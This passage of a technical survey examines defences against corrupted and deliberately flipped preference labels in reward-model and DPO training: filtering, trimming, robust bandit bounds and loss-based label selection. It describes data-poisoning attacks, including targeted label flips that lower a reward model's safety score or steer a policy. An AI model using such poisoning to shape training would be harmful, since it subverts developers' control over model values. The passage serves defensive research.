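A randomised version drops the thin-tail condition. It deletes each point with a probability proportional to a suspicion score, and in expectation it removes at least as many bad points as honest ones. Its guarantee is weaker. With probability at least two-thirds, it keeps at least a 1 − 6ε share of the original honest points, which is only 70% at 5% corruption. Another variant reduces the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them. The version in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) always takes more weight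 from bad points than from honest ones, and works for any corrupted share below one half.

Stability also requires enough data. For thin-tailed data, Diakonikolas and Kane's result requires a sample of order d/ε², the same size as the crossover. With less data, honest points can have a large variance in some directions by chance. With 100,000 honest points and 4,096 features, the most variable direction has a variance of about 1.45, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. An attacker with 5% of the points could move the average by 0.1 while adding only 0.2 to the variance in one direction, and this chance variation can hide an increase that small. The filter is therefore least reliable on small datasets, where losing honest data also hurts most.

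In preference data, flipping a label changes neither response, so a filter that uses only the responses' features will miss it. A better choice is to filter the gradients, which show how each comparison would change each parameter. Diakonikolas and Kane describe how to use robust averages to train many kinds of model. But a group of honest people with an unusual shared taste also shifts the gradients in one direction, and the variance can't distinguish them from an attack.

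### Guarantees for a fixed set of comparisons

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to offline RLHF, where the system learns from a fixed dataset. An attacker may inspect the data and rewrite any share ε of the comparisons, both the responses and the labels. The paper calls this Huber contamination, but it is a stronger threat, because Huber's adversary adds bad data without seeing the honest data.

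Their method first fits a reward model to the share 1 − ε of comparisons to which the model assigns the highest probability, which is a form of trimming. The basic version also runs a spectral filter on the features. The method then learns a policy, a rule for choosing responses, with another algorithm that tolerates corruption. The versions that need less coverage choose the policy to do well even if the true reward is the least favourable one consistent with the data.

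The analysis assumes that rewards are linear in known features, which would fit a reward model with one trainable layer on top of a frozen language model. The assumption does not hold in the usual practice of training the whole network, where bad labels can change the features too.

The guarantee depends heavily on coverage, or how well the comparisons sample the differences that matter. The table gives the bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the target policy.

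| What the comparisons must cover | Bound grows in proportion to | Reduction in ε that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features | almost ε (slightly slower) | a little over 2-fold |
| Every combination that matters for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 16-fold |
| The same, with especially good coverage of the target policy's average features | √ε | 4-fold |

Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate on a topic that few comparisons address, such as medical advice in the earlier example. The bound in the first row is roughly proportional to ε divided by the variation in the least-covered direction. A filter that deletes rare comparisons reduces that variation, so it can increase both the sampling error and the bias from any corruption it misses.

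The condition in the first row is also strict, requiring the variation in the least-covered direction to be at least 5ε. For a single-step task with features scaled as in the paper, the variation across all d directions adds up to at most 4, so the least-covered direction has at most 4/d. The theorem can therefore apply only if ε is at most 0.8/d, which is 0.8% for 100 features and about 0.02% for 4,096.

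The guarantees with weaker coverage conditions require very large datasets. The second row needs a number of comparisons proportional to d⁵/ε³, which is 800 million for ten features (d = 10) and 5% corruption (ε = 0.05), ignoring constants. A method can need far less data in practice than its proof requires, so this figure is not an estimate of how much a developer should collect. But Mandal and colleagues also say that most of their bounds have an additional term of order 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, which they ignore by assuming N is large enough. Their main results therefore describe large datasets, where corruption dominates, and leave out the sampling error that makes filtering risky on small ones.

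### Guarantees when the system chooses its comparisons

In a duelling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options, learns which one a person prefers, and uses the answer to choose the next pair. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time. Because the algorithm selects its own comparisons, the results below do not assume coverage.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees each true answer and can flip up to C of them over T rounds. Rewards are again linear in d known features. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

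(d√T + dC)/κ

The first term is present even when every answer is clean, and the flips add the second. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better. The terms are equal when C = √T, which is 100 flips in 10,000 rounds or 1,000 in a million. Preparing for that many flips at most doubles the bound, but preparing for a fixed percentage of flips multiplies it by a larger factor as T grows.

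The constant κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward gaps. Dividing by κ multiplies the regret bound by about 5 if gaps never exceed 1, and by about 150 if they can reach 5, because labels carry little information about the size of the gap when one option is much better than the other. For the logistic function used in reward models, Di and colleagues have a second algorithm that removes κ from the main clean-data term, but κ remains in the term for flipped labels.

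Both algorithms give less weight to comparisons in directions where they have little data, because one flipped label could do the most damage there. They do this without identifying which labels are false, so honest answers in those directions also count for less, and the defence loses sample efficiency.

Ordinary human error may be no easier to handle than an adversary. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied people whose judgements improve with practice, so that the error in round t shrinks in proportion to t^(ρ−1) and the total error grows as T^ρ. They proved that regret must be at least of order d × max(√T, T^ρ) in the worst case, even if the algorithm knows ρ. This holds for linear rewards as well as for the curved ones they mainly study. With ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is ten times as high as for perfect feedback.

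They also measured how protection affects regret when no one makes errors. Their algorithm tolerates more corruption if it learns more slowly. Over 10,000 rounds, one setting tolerates total corruption of up to about 1,000 and has regret of order 100 on clean data. A more cautious setting tolerates about 3,200, but on some problems its regret on clean data is of order 1,000. Tolerating about three times as much corruption can therefore increase regret on clean data about tenfold. This trade-off applies to the paper's gradient-based algorithms and may not hold for every method.

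The newest of these bounds concerns worst cases. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure a policy by its average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. Over K episodes with at most C flipped labels, the main terms of the regret bound are

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

When α is 1, the policy is judged on all outcomes and the bound has the same form as that of Di and colleagues. When α is 0.2, the clean term grows by a factor of 2.2 and the term for flips by a factor of 5. A developer who cares mainly about rare bad outcomes should therefore be willing to give up more sample efficiency for protection against flips.

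This analysis also assumes linear rewards with known features, and the algorithm needs an upper limit on the number of flips. The C in the bound is that limit, so a developer who allows for 1,000 flips gets the guarantee for 1,000 even if no one flips anything.

Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulation with two features and 6,000 episodes. With 20 flips and α at 0.2, a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally had a regret of about 5,400, and weighting them by uncertainty reduced this to about 2,600. But a method with no protection sometimes had lower regret than either. The unprotected method's uncertainty estimates became unreliable as flips increased, and with 80 flips, or 1.3% of the labels, they failed to contain the true reward in every trial. Over a run this short, the caution that kept the robust methods' estimates valid could lose more reward than the flips did.

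## What does trimming cost when someone flips labels on purpose?

A small number of deliberately flipped labels can change a trained model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) lowered a reward model's score on a safety test from 92.3 to 83.1 by flipping 0.5% of its roughly 102,000 labels.

One defence deletes the comparisons where a flipped label would do the most damage, without checking whether anyone has flipped them. It works well when the attacker has flipped those same labels. But it left the model further from the one trained on clean labels than no defence did when the attack was aimed at a particular outcome. The deleted comparisons also tend to be the most informative, so deleting them can reduce what the model learns by more than their number suggests.

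Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) call this defence Trim-K Robust-DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They also propose a gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, which down-weights the same comparisons. Both train the policy with DPO.

### How Trim-K chooses what to delete

The method assumes a log-linear policy. Like a linear reward model, this policy scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. The probability of a response is proportional to e raised to that score. Training changes only the weights, θ.

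Let v be the features of the labelled winner minus those of the labelled loser. An honest label pushes the weights in the direction of v, and a flipped label pushes them the other way. The two forces always add up to 1, like the 0.27 and 0.73 in the earlier example, because each is the probability the model gave to one of the two outcomes. A flip therefore always changes the gradient by βv, where β is the constant in the DPO loss. The length of that vector is the comparison's impact score:

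s = β‖v‖

The score does not depend on θ, so a developer can compute it before training starts. An attacker cannot change a comparison's score by flipping its label, because swapping winner and loser only reverses the direction of v.

Trim-K then works as follows:

1. Choose K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels.
2. Compute the impact score of each of the N comparisons.
3. Rank the comparisons from highest score to lowest.
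4. Delete the top K and run ordinary DPO on the rest.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all N comparisons but gives each of the top K a weight below 1. The comparison with rank r, where 1 is the highest score, gets

weight = e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

This is almost the same as deletion when τ is small and almost the same as ordinary DPO when τ is large. In the main experiment, with K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top comparison has a weight of 0.09, the one halfway down the list has 0.30, and those near the cutoff have almost 1. Together, the K comparisons keep about 38% of their original weight.

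Trim-K removes comparisons that could distort the estimate if their labels were wrong, so it deletes the same ones from a clean dataset as from a corrupted one. A high impact score is therefore not evidence that a label is wrong. The spectral filter described earlier, by contrast, is designed to find bad data that have visibly distorted the estimate.

### Clean defence bias and surviving attack bias

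Yang and colleagues measure error against DPO trained on the full dataset with every label unflipped. At any point in training, they split the gap between the two gradients into two parts:

total error = clean defence bias + surviving attack bias

Clean defence bias is the error a defence causes even when no label is corrupted. Surviving attack bias is the error caused by corrupted labels that the defence leaves in. Let δ be the highest impact score among the comparisons that remain, and S the average score of those deleted. For hard trimming, the size of each part has an upper limit:

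clean defence bias ≤ (K/N) × (δ + S)

surviving attack bias ≤ K/(N − K) × δ

The second limit covers the worst case, in which all K flips remain after trimming. It holds for any choice of flips, even by an attacker who knows the defence. Both limits depend on the corrupted share, K/N, so collecting more data does not shrink them if that share stays the same, as in contamination theory.

For soft trimming, let w be a comparison's weight, W the sum of the weights, and D = N − W the total weight removed. The clean defence bias is at most [D × average score + sum of (1 − w)s]/W. The surviving attack bias is at most the sum of the K largest values of w × s, divided by W.

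These limits cannot show that trimming is worthwhile. Suppose K is 10% of the data, δ is 1.0 and S is 1.2. With trimming, the clean defence bias is at most 0.22 and the surviving attack bias is at most 0.11, for a total of 0.33. With no defence, the only bias comes from the attack, and it is at most (K/N) × S = 0.12. The limit with trimming is always higher, because the limit on clean defence bias alone exceeds (K/N) × S. Soft trimming has the same problem.

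The case for trimming therefore depends on the actual clean defence bias being well below its limit. The bias will be that low if the deleted comparisons push the weights in about the same direction, and about as strongly, as the remaining ones. Yang and colleagues don't claim that their bounds rank the methods, and they use experiments to do so.

### The deleted comparisons teach the most

A large feature difference makes a comparison dangerous when its label is flipped and useful when it is honest. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a standard measure, Fisher information, to work out how much each comparison teaches a linear reward model. If the model gives one response a probability p of winning, the information grows in proportion to

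p(1 − p) × ‖v‖²

Doubling the feature difference quadruples the information if p stays the same. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both sides are equally likely to win, and falls to about a fifth of its maximum when one side has a 95% chance. Deleting a comparison with a high impact score therefore loses little information if the outcome was predictable, but a lot if it was uncertain.

The same authors tested using this measure to choose which comparisons to label. They trained small neural reward models on two datasets, with responses from three language models and labels from an existing reward model instead of human annotators. For the same number of labels, choosing comparisons by their combined information gave better rankings than choosing the ones the model was least sure about. Trim-K does nearly the reverse of choosing by combined information, because it deletes the largest feature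 differences first.

This loss also appears in the guarantee for the trained weights. Over any length of training, the distance between the defended weights and the clean ones is at most

total error / μ, where μ = β² × c × λ

Here μ is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. When the curvature is low, a small error in the gradient can move the weights a long way. The factor c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) for any remaining comparison during training. The factor λ is the average squared feature difference in the direction where the remaining comparisons differ least.

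Suppose 30% of comparisons have a feature difference of length 1.4 and the rest have one of length 0.7, with the differences spread evenly over all directions. Deleting the comparisons with the longer differences lowers the average squared length from 0.93 to 0.49. If c stays the same, the curvature falls by 47%, and the limit on how far the weights can move almost doubles for the same total error. The limit on the divergence between the two policies grows with the square of that distance, so it becomes 3.6 times as large.

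Results on real data may be better than this. Deletion can only raise c or leave it unchanged, and λ might stay about the same if the deleted comparisons differed mainly in directions that the remaining ones cover well. But the total information always falls. In the example, deleting 30% of the comparisons removes 63% of the total information if p is near 50% throughout.

### Results with 48,000 flipped labels

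The main experiment used Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, with 160,000 comparisons for training and 40,000 held out. A small, frozen text encoder turned each response into 384 features, so the policy had 384 weights. Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what real attackers do. They gave the defence the correct value of K.

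They then measured each policy's KL divergence from clean DPO on 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate responses each. KL divergence is zero when two policies give every response the same probability, and it does not measure the quality of the responses. Some versions add a penalty of (λ′/2) × (distance from the starting weights)² to the loss, with λ′ = 0.001.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on high-impact comparisons | Targeted attack |
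|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no defence | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Hard trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Hard trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

When the flips fall on the highest-impact comparisons, hard trimming cuts the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and soft trimming cuts it to 0.064. This is the best case for Trim-K, because the attack and the defence use the same ranking and trimming deletes every flipped label. The remaining 0.018 is all clean defence bias, because hard trimming produces the same divergence when it deletes the same 48,000 comparisons from a dataset with no flips.

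The targeted attack tries to move the policy towards one the attacker has chosen. Against this attack, both kinds of trimming did worse than no defence. Only 42% of the flipped labels were among the top 48,000 comparisons, so hard trimming removed 20,232 flipped labels and 27,768 honest ones, and the flip rate fell only from 30% to 25%. If the flips had been random with respect to content, this would have raised the effective sample size slightly, from 25,600 to about 28,500. But the remaining flips all moved the policy in the attacker's chosen direction, and trimming had removed many of the honest labels that most strongly counteracted them.

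The penalty limited the targeted attack much more than trimming did. It adds λ′ to the curvature, so the same error moves the weights less, and by itself it reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding hard trimming reduced the divergence by a further 9.3%, to 0.118, and adding soft trimming instead reduced it by 4.9%, to 0.123. Some of that gain did not depend on the impact score. Deleting the same number of comparisons at random from those with a score above zero reduced the divergence to about 0.127. This achieved a quarter of the improvement from hard trimming, possibly because the penalty has more influence when fewer informative labels counteract it.

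Two existing methods for handling shifts in the population of annotators did even better against the targeted attack, at 0.103 and 0.107, without deleting any data. They also have a drawback, since both diverge by about 0.09 to 0.10 on clean data.

Under random flips, trimming made almost no difference. It was not worthwhile by the break-even rule, because only about 30% of the deleted labels were flipped and the threshold at this flip rate is 40%. The tiny improvement is consistent with the rule, which concerns learning the right ranking. The divergence also depends on the size of the weights, which random flips shrink. A loss correction that reverses this shrinkage gave a divergence of 0.010, so the shrinkage probably accounts for most of the 0.041 divergence. Under the targeted attack, the same correction gave a divergence of 1.079, nearly four times the divergence with no defence.

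### What it costs to expect too many flips

The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, so a developer who does not know that number has reason to set K high.

To measure the harm from overestimating K, Yang and colleagues set it to 48,000 on a dataset with no flipped labels. The divergence was 0.018 for hard trimming and 0.007 for soft trimming, compared with zero for ordinary DPO. Deleting 30% of the labels when none were flipped caused a little under half as much divergence as leaving in 30% random flips.

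The choice of which comparisons to delete contributed to that harm. In a version with the penalty, deleting by impact score on clean data led to a divergence 0.0086 higher than deleting the same number at random, and the gap was nearly the same in each of ten trials. The gap for soft trimming was 0.0042. This supports the idea that high-impact comparisons are more useful than average when their labels are honest.

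Trimming also removed more than 30% of the useful data. In 35,256 of the 160,000 comparisons, the two responses had identical features, so the model could learn nothing from their labels. The encoder reads only 256 tokens of the prompt and response together, so a long Reddit post may have filled the space before the response began. Trimming never removes these comparisons, so the 48,000 it deleted were 38% of those the model could learn from.

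Whether these defenses are worth using depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose the labels are either all clean or subject to the 30% attack on high-impact comparisons, and divergence is equally bad in both cases. Hard trimming raises divergence by 0.018 if there is no attack and lowers it by 0.137 if there is one, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 12%. For soft trimming, the threshold is 7%. If the attack is the targeted one instead, neither form of trimming is worthwhile at any probability without the penalty. The penalty alone raises divergence by 0.069 on clean data and lowers it by 0.159 under the targeted attack, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of that attack is above 30%.

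A defence has less damage to prevent when the attack is smaller. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at four sizes on three datasets, using 6,000 training comparisons from each and the correct K. The third dataset, UltraFeedback, contains preferences from an AI judge. The table compares no defence with hard trimming plus the penalty. Its divergences cover only the two responses in each held-out comparison, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones.

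| Labels flipped | Stanford: none / defended | HH-RLHF: none / defended | UltraFeedback: none / defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the defence at least doubled the divergence on every dataset. At 10%, it left the divergence roughly unchanged on the Stanford data and still increased it on the other two. At 20% and above, it reduced the divergence on all three, but nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty, since adding hard trimming to it never changed the result by more than 0.004. Hard trimming without the penalty did not beat ordinary DPO in any of the twelve cases.

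A final test kept the attack at 20% and varied K, the amount trimmed, from zero to 32% of the data. Without the penalty, a larger K generally increased the divergence. On HH-RLHF, it rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.098 when K was 16% and 0.110 when K was 32%. With the penalty, K had little effect. Raising it from zero to 32% lowered the divergence by 8% on the Stanford data, 5% on UltraFeedback and 1% on HH-RLHF.

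When the authors chose K by its performance on held-out comparisons, hard trimming did best with K at zero without the penalty and at 32% with it, in eight of nine runs each. The true share of flipped labels was 20%, so the best-performing K is a poor estimate of the number of flips. Choosing K this way also relied on a policy trained on clean labels, which a developer facing a real attack would not have.

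Shi and colleagues saw signs of a similar drawback in reward models, though they used a different measure to choose which comparisons to delete. Deleting 4% raised their larger model's safety score from 94.9 to 96.5, but deleting 10% raised it only to 95.8. They think the heavier deletion removed rare borderline cases that help the model generalise.

### What changes when the features can move

The impact score is exact only because the features are fixed. The same calculation would apply to a linear reward model, although Yang and colleagues did not train one. When DPO trains the whole network, the effect of a flip depends on how the log-probabilities of both responses change with every parameter. This varies during training, so a comparison that looked harmless at the start may become influential later. The loss is also no longer guaranteed to have positive curvature, so the bound on the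 weights does not carry over.

Yang and colleagues tried a small neural network with eight hidden units on the Stanford data, again with a targeted 30% attack. Hard trimming alone raised the divergence from 0.213 to 0.297. With the penalty, trimming lowered it from 0.141 to 0.115, a larger relative reduction than in the log-linear case. Recomputing the impact scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. On clean data with the same K, hard trimming raised the divergence by 0.049 and soft trimming raised it by 0.013. The network has fewer than 300 trainable parameters, so these results are weak evidence about models with billions.

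Average divergence could also miss a concentrated attack. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the planted labels lowered the safety score by nine points but lowered the score for ordinary chat only from 89.4 to 89.1. A defence could look successful on a broad set of prompts while failing on the few the attacker targeted.

Some evidence from full language models suggests that it is better to keep the most distinct pairs than to delete them. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes DPO training meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70% of the comparisons, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% in one model and from 74.4% to 33.4% in the other. When two responses are very similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the preferred one, and the lost probability can go to harmful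 answers. Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the most distinct responses prevented the drop.

Trim-K keeps the similar pairs and deletes the distinct ones, so it could make this problem worse. But it measures similarity differently from *Unintentional Unalignment*. The measure that predicted which comparisons caused the harm in that paper combines the model's internal representations across all the tokens in both responses, and two simpler measures failed to predict this. A high impact score may therefore not identify the comparisons that protected those models.

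## Can a filter tell a wrong label from a hard comparison?

A filter can only partly distinguish wrong labels from hard comparisons. In crowd-sourced data, the labels that fit a reward model worst are mostly wrong, and reversing them can improve the model. But correct labels on close calls and unusual cases also fit badly, and no threshold on the misfit separates all of them from errors. Studies have found conflicting results on whether deleting those comparisons helps.

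### Why filters look for surprising labels

Trim-K ranks comparisons without regard to which response won. Most other filters rank them by loss, which is higher when a model gives the label a lower probability. Loss-based selection keeps low-loss comparisons and treats the rest as suspect.

The method relies on neural networks' tendency to fit common patterns before they memorise individual errors. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds its filter on this tendency. Consider 1,000 similar comparisons, 50 of them with flipped labels. At the start, the model gives each outcome a 50% chance, so every label pushes the prediction with a force of 0.5, and the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones by 475 to 25. Once the model gives the correct outcome a 90% chance, the totals are 95 and 45, and at 95% they are equal. From then on, the model can reduce its loss only by memorising details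 that set the 50 flipped comparisons apart. A large network can do this, and its loss on the flipped labels then falls too.

A filter therefore has to measure the loss early in training or on comparisons the model has not trained on. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) take the second approach for DPO. They split the data in half, train a model on each half and use it to compute the loss on the other half. They repeat this with three random splits and average the results.

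### Three causes of a high loss

Suppose a reward model has learned, mostly from everyday questions, to score detailed answers higher than short ones. The table shows three comparisons whose labels the model gives a low probability.

| Comparison | Labelled winner | Reward gap | Loss | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full explanation of photosynthesis against "I don't know" | "I don't know", by a slip | −2 | 2.13 | Reverse the label |
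| Two equally good summaries | The first | −0.1 | 0.74 | Keep it |
| A short, correct drug dose against a long answer with a dangerous dose | The short answer, correctly | −2 | 2.13 | Keep it |

A filter that deletes every comparison with a loss above 2 removes the slip and the drug-dose comparison. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 removes all three. No threshold removes the slip while keeping the drug-dose comparison, which is probably the most valuable of the three because it corrects a dangerous mistake in the model.

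More examples could help distinguish a wrong label from a hard comparison. If the model saw enough questions about drug doses to raise the reward gap on the hard comparison to +1, the loss on it would fall to 0.31, while the loss on the mislabeled comparison would stay at 2.13. But a filter that runs too early deletes the drug-dose comparisons the model would have learned from.

Wrong labels are hard to identify in close comparisons, even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random and the model predicts exactly how often honest annotators would choose each response. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular label was flipped.

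| Probability the model gives the opposite outcome | Loss | Chance that the label is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 10% |
| 75% | 1.39 | 25% |
| 90% | 2.30 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 92% |

When honest annotators split evenly between two options, a label gives no information about whether it was flipped. If they split 90% to 10% and a random 10% of labels are flipped, half of the labels favoring the less popular option are honest.

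Deleting honest upsets also distorts the scores. If 1,000 honest labels on similar comparisons split 800 to 200, the correct reward gap is 1.39. Deleting half of the upsets raises the fitted gap to 2.08, and deleting all of them lets it grow without limit.

### Averaging the reward gaps of ten models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. They averaged the ten reward gaps for each comparison. A strongly negative average suggests a wrong label, an average near zero suggests a close call, and a large positive one suggests a clear preference.

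Their examples fit these categories. The ten models' average gap was −5.86 for a comparison whose label preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. It was 0.003 for a comparison between two similar follow-up questions about a running routine, and 9.16 for one in which the preferred response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied it.

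About 25% of the training comparisons had a negative average gap, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. To check the ranking, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to relabel held-out comparisons in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the group with the lowest gaps, 54% of a group near zero and 96% of the group with the highest gaps. If GPT-4 was right, about five-sixths of the labels in the lowest group were wrong. By the break-even rule, a developer should reverse the labels in such a group rather than delete the comparisons.

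They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data, ranked by average gap:

- The lowest two tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing their labels made them useful.
- The next two tenths produced models that were right about half the time.
- The remaining tenths produced much better models, but the top tenth did not produce the best one. Its training loss fell quickly to almost zero while its validation loss rose, which the authors attribute to learning surface patterns.

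Softening the labels in the top tenth, which trains the model toward less than complete certainty, improved the result. An obvious comparison may have several differences that each predict the winner, such as a refusal phrase or a longer answer, and a model can reach a low loss by learning the simplest one.

Choosing a filter by its score on the original validation set would have led to the wrong conclusion. Ordinary training scored higher on that set than methods that reversed or softened suspect labels, because the validation labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels. When tested against labels from GPT-4, the models trained with those methods did better overall and fluctuated less. They also made later reinforcement learning more stable. GPT-4 judged the resulting language models clearly better on harmful prompts but only slightly better on ordinary ones.

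These experiments are old, and the exact percentages may not apply to newer models or datasets. The pattern is still useful because it shows that the lowest reward gaps can identify wrong labels, while slightly higher gaps can identify labels that are merely unclear.

### RIME's two thresholds

RIME, also from 2024, learns rewards for simulated robots from comparisons of short clips of their behaviour. It sorts comparisons by loss into three groups:

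1. Below a lower threshold, keep the label.
2. Above an upper threshold, reverse it.
3. Between the two, leave the comparison out.

The lower threshold comes from a theorem. If every honest label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives every honest outcome a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped label therefore has a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. With ρ at 0.1, honest losses are at most 0.1 and flipped ones at least 2.35, so the groups are easy to separate.

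The theorem guarantees a separation between flipped and honest labels only if no honest comparison is hard, but hard comparisons are what make filtering difficult. A single honest toss-up raises ρ to 0.69, and the theorem then guarantees only that flipped labels have a loss of at least 0.69 too. With the drug-dose comparison in the data, ρ is 2.13 and the guaranteed minimum loss for flipped labels falls to 0.13.

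In practice, RIME estimates ρ from the comparisons it accepted in the previous update and adds a tolerance that grows with the spread of the losses. The tolerance starts large because a robot that is still learning keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour, and it shrinks over time.

Early mistakes can accumulate because the model's errors determine which labels it learns from next. To give the filter a better starting point, RIME, a method by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, first trains the reward model to favour unfamiliar situations, which the robot also seeks while exploring. With 30% of labels flipped, performance on two walking tasks dropped less when training on preferences began, and recovered faster, than without this first step. Across six manipulation and movement tasks, RIME outperformed earlier methods when labels were noisy.

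The main tests used a scripted teacher that added up the true rewards in each clip, picked the clip with the higher total, and then flipped some answers at random. Its errors were therefore no more likely on close comparisons than on easy ones, and its other answers always matched the true rewards. The results show that RIME copes with random flips, but they are weak evidence that it can distinguish errors from the hard comparisons in human data.

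### SelectiveRM and labels that match nothing

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, looks at similar responses as well as the one in question. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here, the method matches labels to the model's predictions. Matching the label on response i to the prediction for response j costs

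squared distance between the two responses' features + loss of label i against prediction j

The method can match a label to the prediction for its own response with little penalty if the two agree. Otherwise, it can match the label to a suitable prediction for a similar response, but the penalty increases with the distance between the responses.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. Partial transport matches only a chosen share κ of the labels and leaves out those with the highest transport cost. With five labels and κ at 80%, it would match four labels that have a cost of 0.1 each and leave out a fifth that has a cost of 1.6. The model then trains on the matched labels, recomputes its predictions and repeats the process.

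Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured the trained models' squared error on unflipped test labels. Their models learn from labels on single responses, not pairs. HelpSteer contains ratings of how helpful a response is, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains ratings of how harmful it is.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
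| Co-Teaching, which keeps items with a low loss | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| ILDE, the best of 15 rival methods | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Full transport with similarity | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Partial transport without similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three, though its lead over ILDE was small on two. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels unmatched, since partial transport without the similarity term still achieved roughly 85% to 90% of the total reduction in error.

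Language models trained with the resulting rewards also improved. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.727 with ordinary reward training to 0.745 with SelectiveRM. On two other safety tests, its score rose from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684.

The method may still leave out a rare but correct label, even though it considers similar responses, because it compares each label with the model's predictions for those responses, not with their labels. If the model is wrong about every question on drug doses, a correct label on one of them won't match the predictions for similar responses. Pan and colleagues measured prediction error, which doesn't show how many correct labels the method left out or which ones.

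The best value of κ was close to the share of labels left unflipped, so a developer has to estimate the flip rate to choose κ. If κ is 80% and no labels have been flipped, the method still leaves out a fifth of them, usually those for the hardest comparisons.

### Are easy comparisons better training data?

Some researchers use the reward gap to choose the most useful comparisons, whether or not the others contain errors. Their results conflict.

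*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tried to isolate difficulty by using a reward model as an oracle, whose scores count as the truth. Easier pairs, those with a larger score gap, gave better results for reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often worked at least as well as training on all of them.

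Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached a similar conclusion on HH-RLHF. They kept the comparisons with the largest reward gaps, trained a reward model on them and used it to tune a language model. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, keeping 60% of the data raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 80% to 90%. Keeping 50% to 60% usually worked best. They think keeping less teaches an oversimplified preference, which fits the weak result that Wang and colleagues got from the top tenth alone.

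Their filter ignores the sign of the gap, so it removes close comparisons but keeps labels that strongly contradict the model's scores. It may remove some wrong labels, but it doesn't target them. Their theoretical argument also assumes that the better response always wins. In real labels, the worse response sometimes wins, which keeps the average loss accurate across many close pairs, so the argument seems to overstate the harm from close comparisons.

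Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) found the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They computed the gaps with a model already trained with DPO and kept the 10% of comparisons where the gap was smallest. This subset beat a random 10% on all four datasets, both for reward models and for DPO. They argue that the gradient is largest when the gap is near zero. But it is larger still when the gap is negative, as it tends to be for flipped labels, and their rule selects the most negative gaps first.

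In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained with DPO on 5,000 comparisons from each of three difficulty levels and found that easier comparisons worked better. The table compares these studies.

| Study | What they trained | Measure of difficulty | Which comparisons worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Reward models, DPO, GRPO | Gap in oracle scores | Easy |
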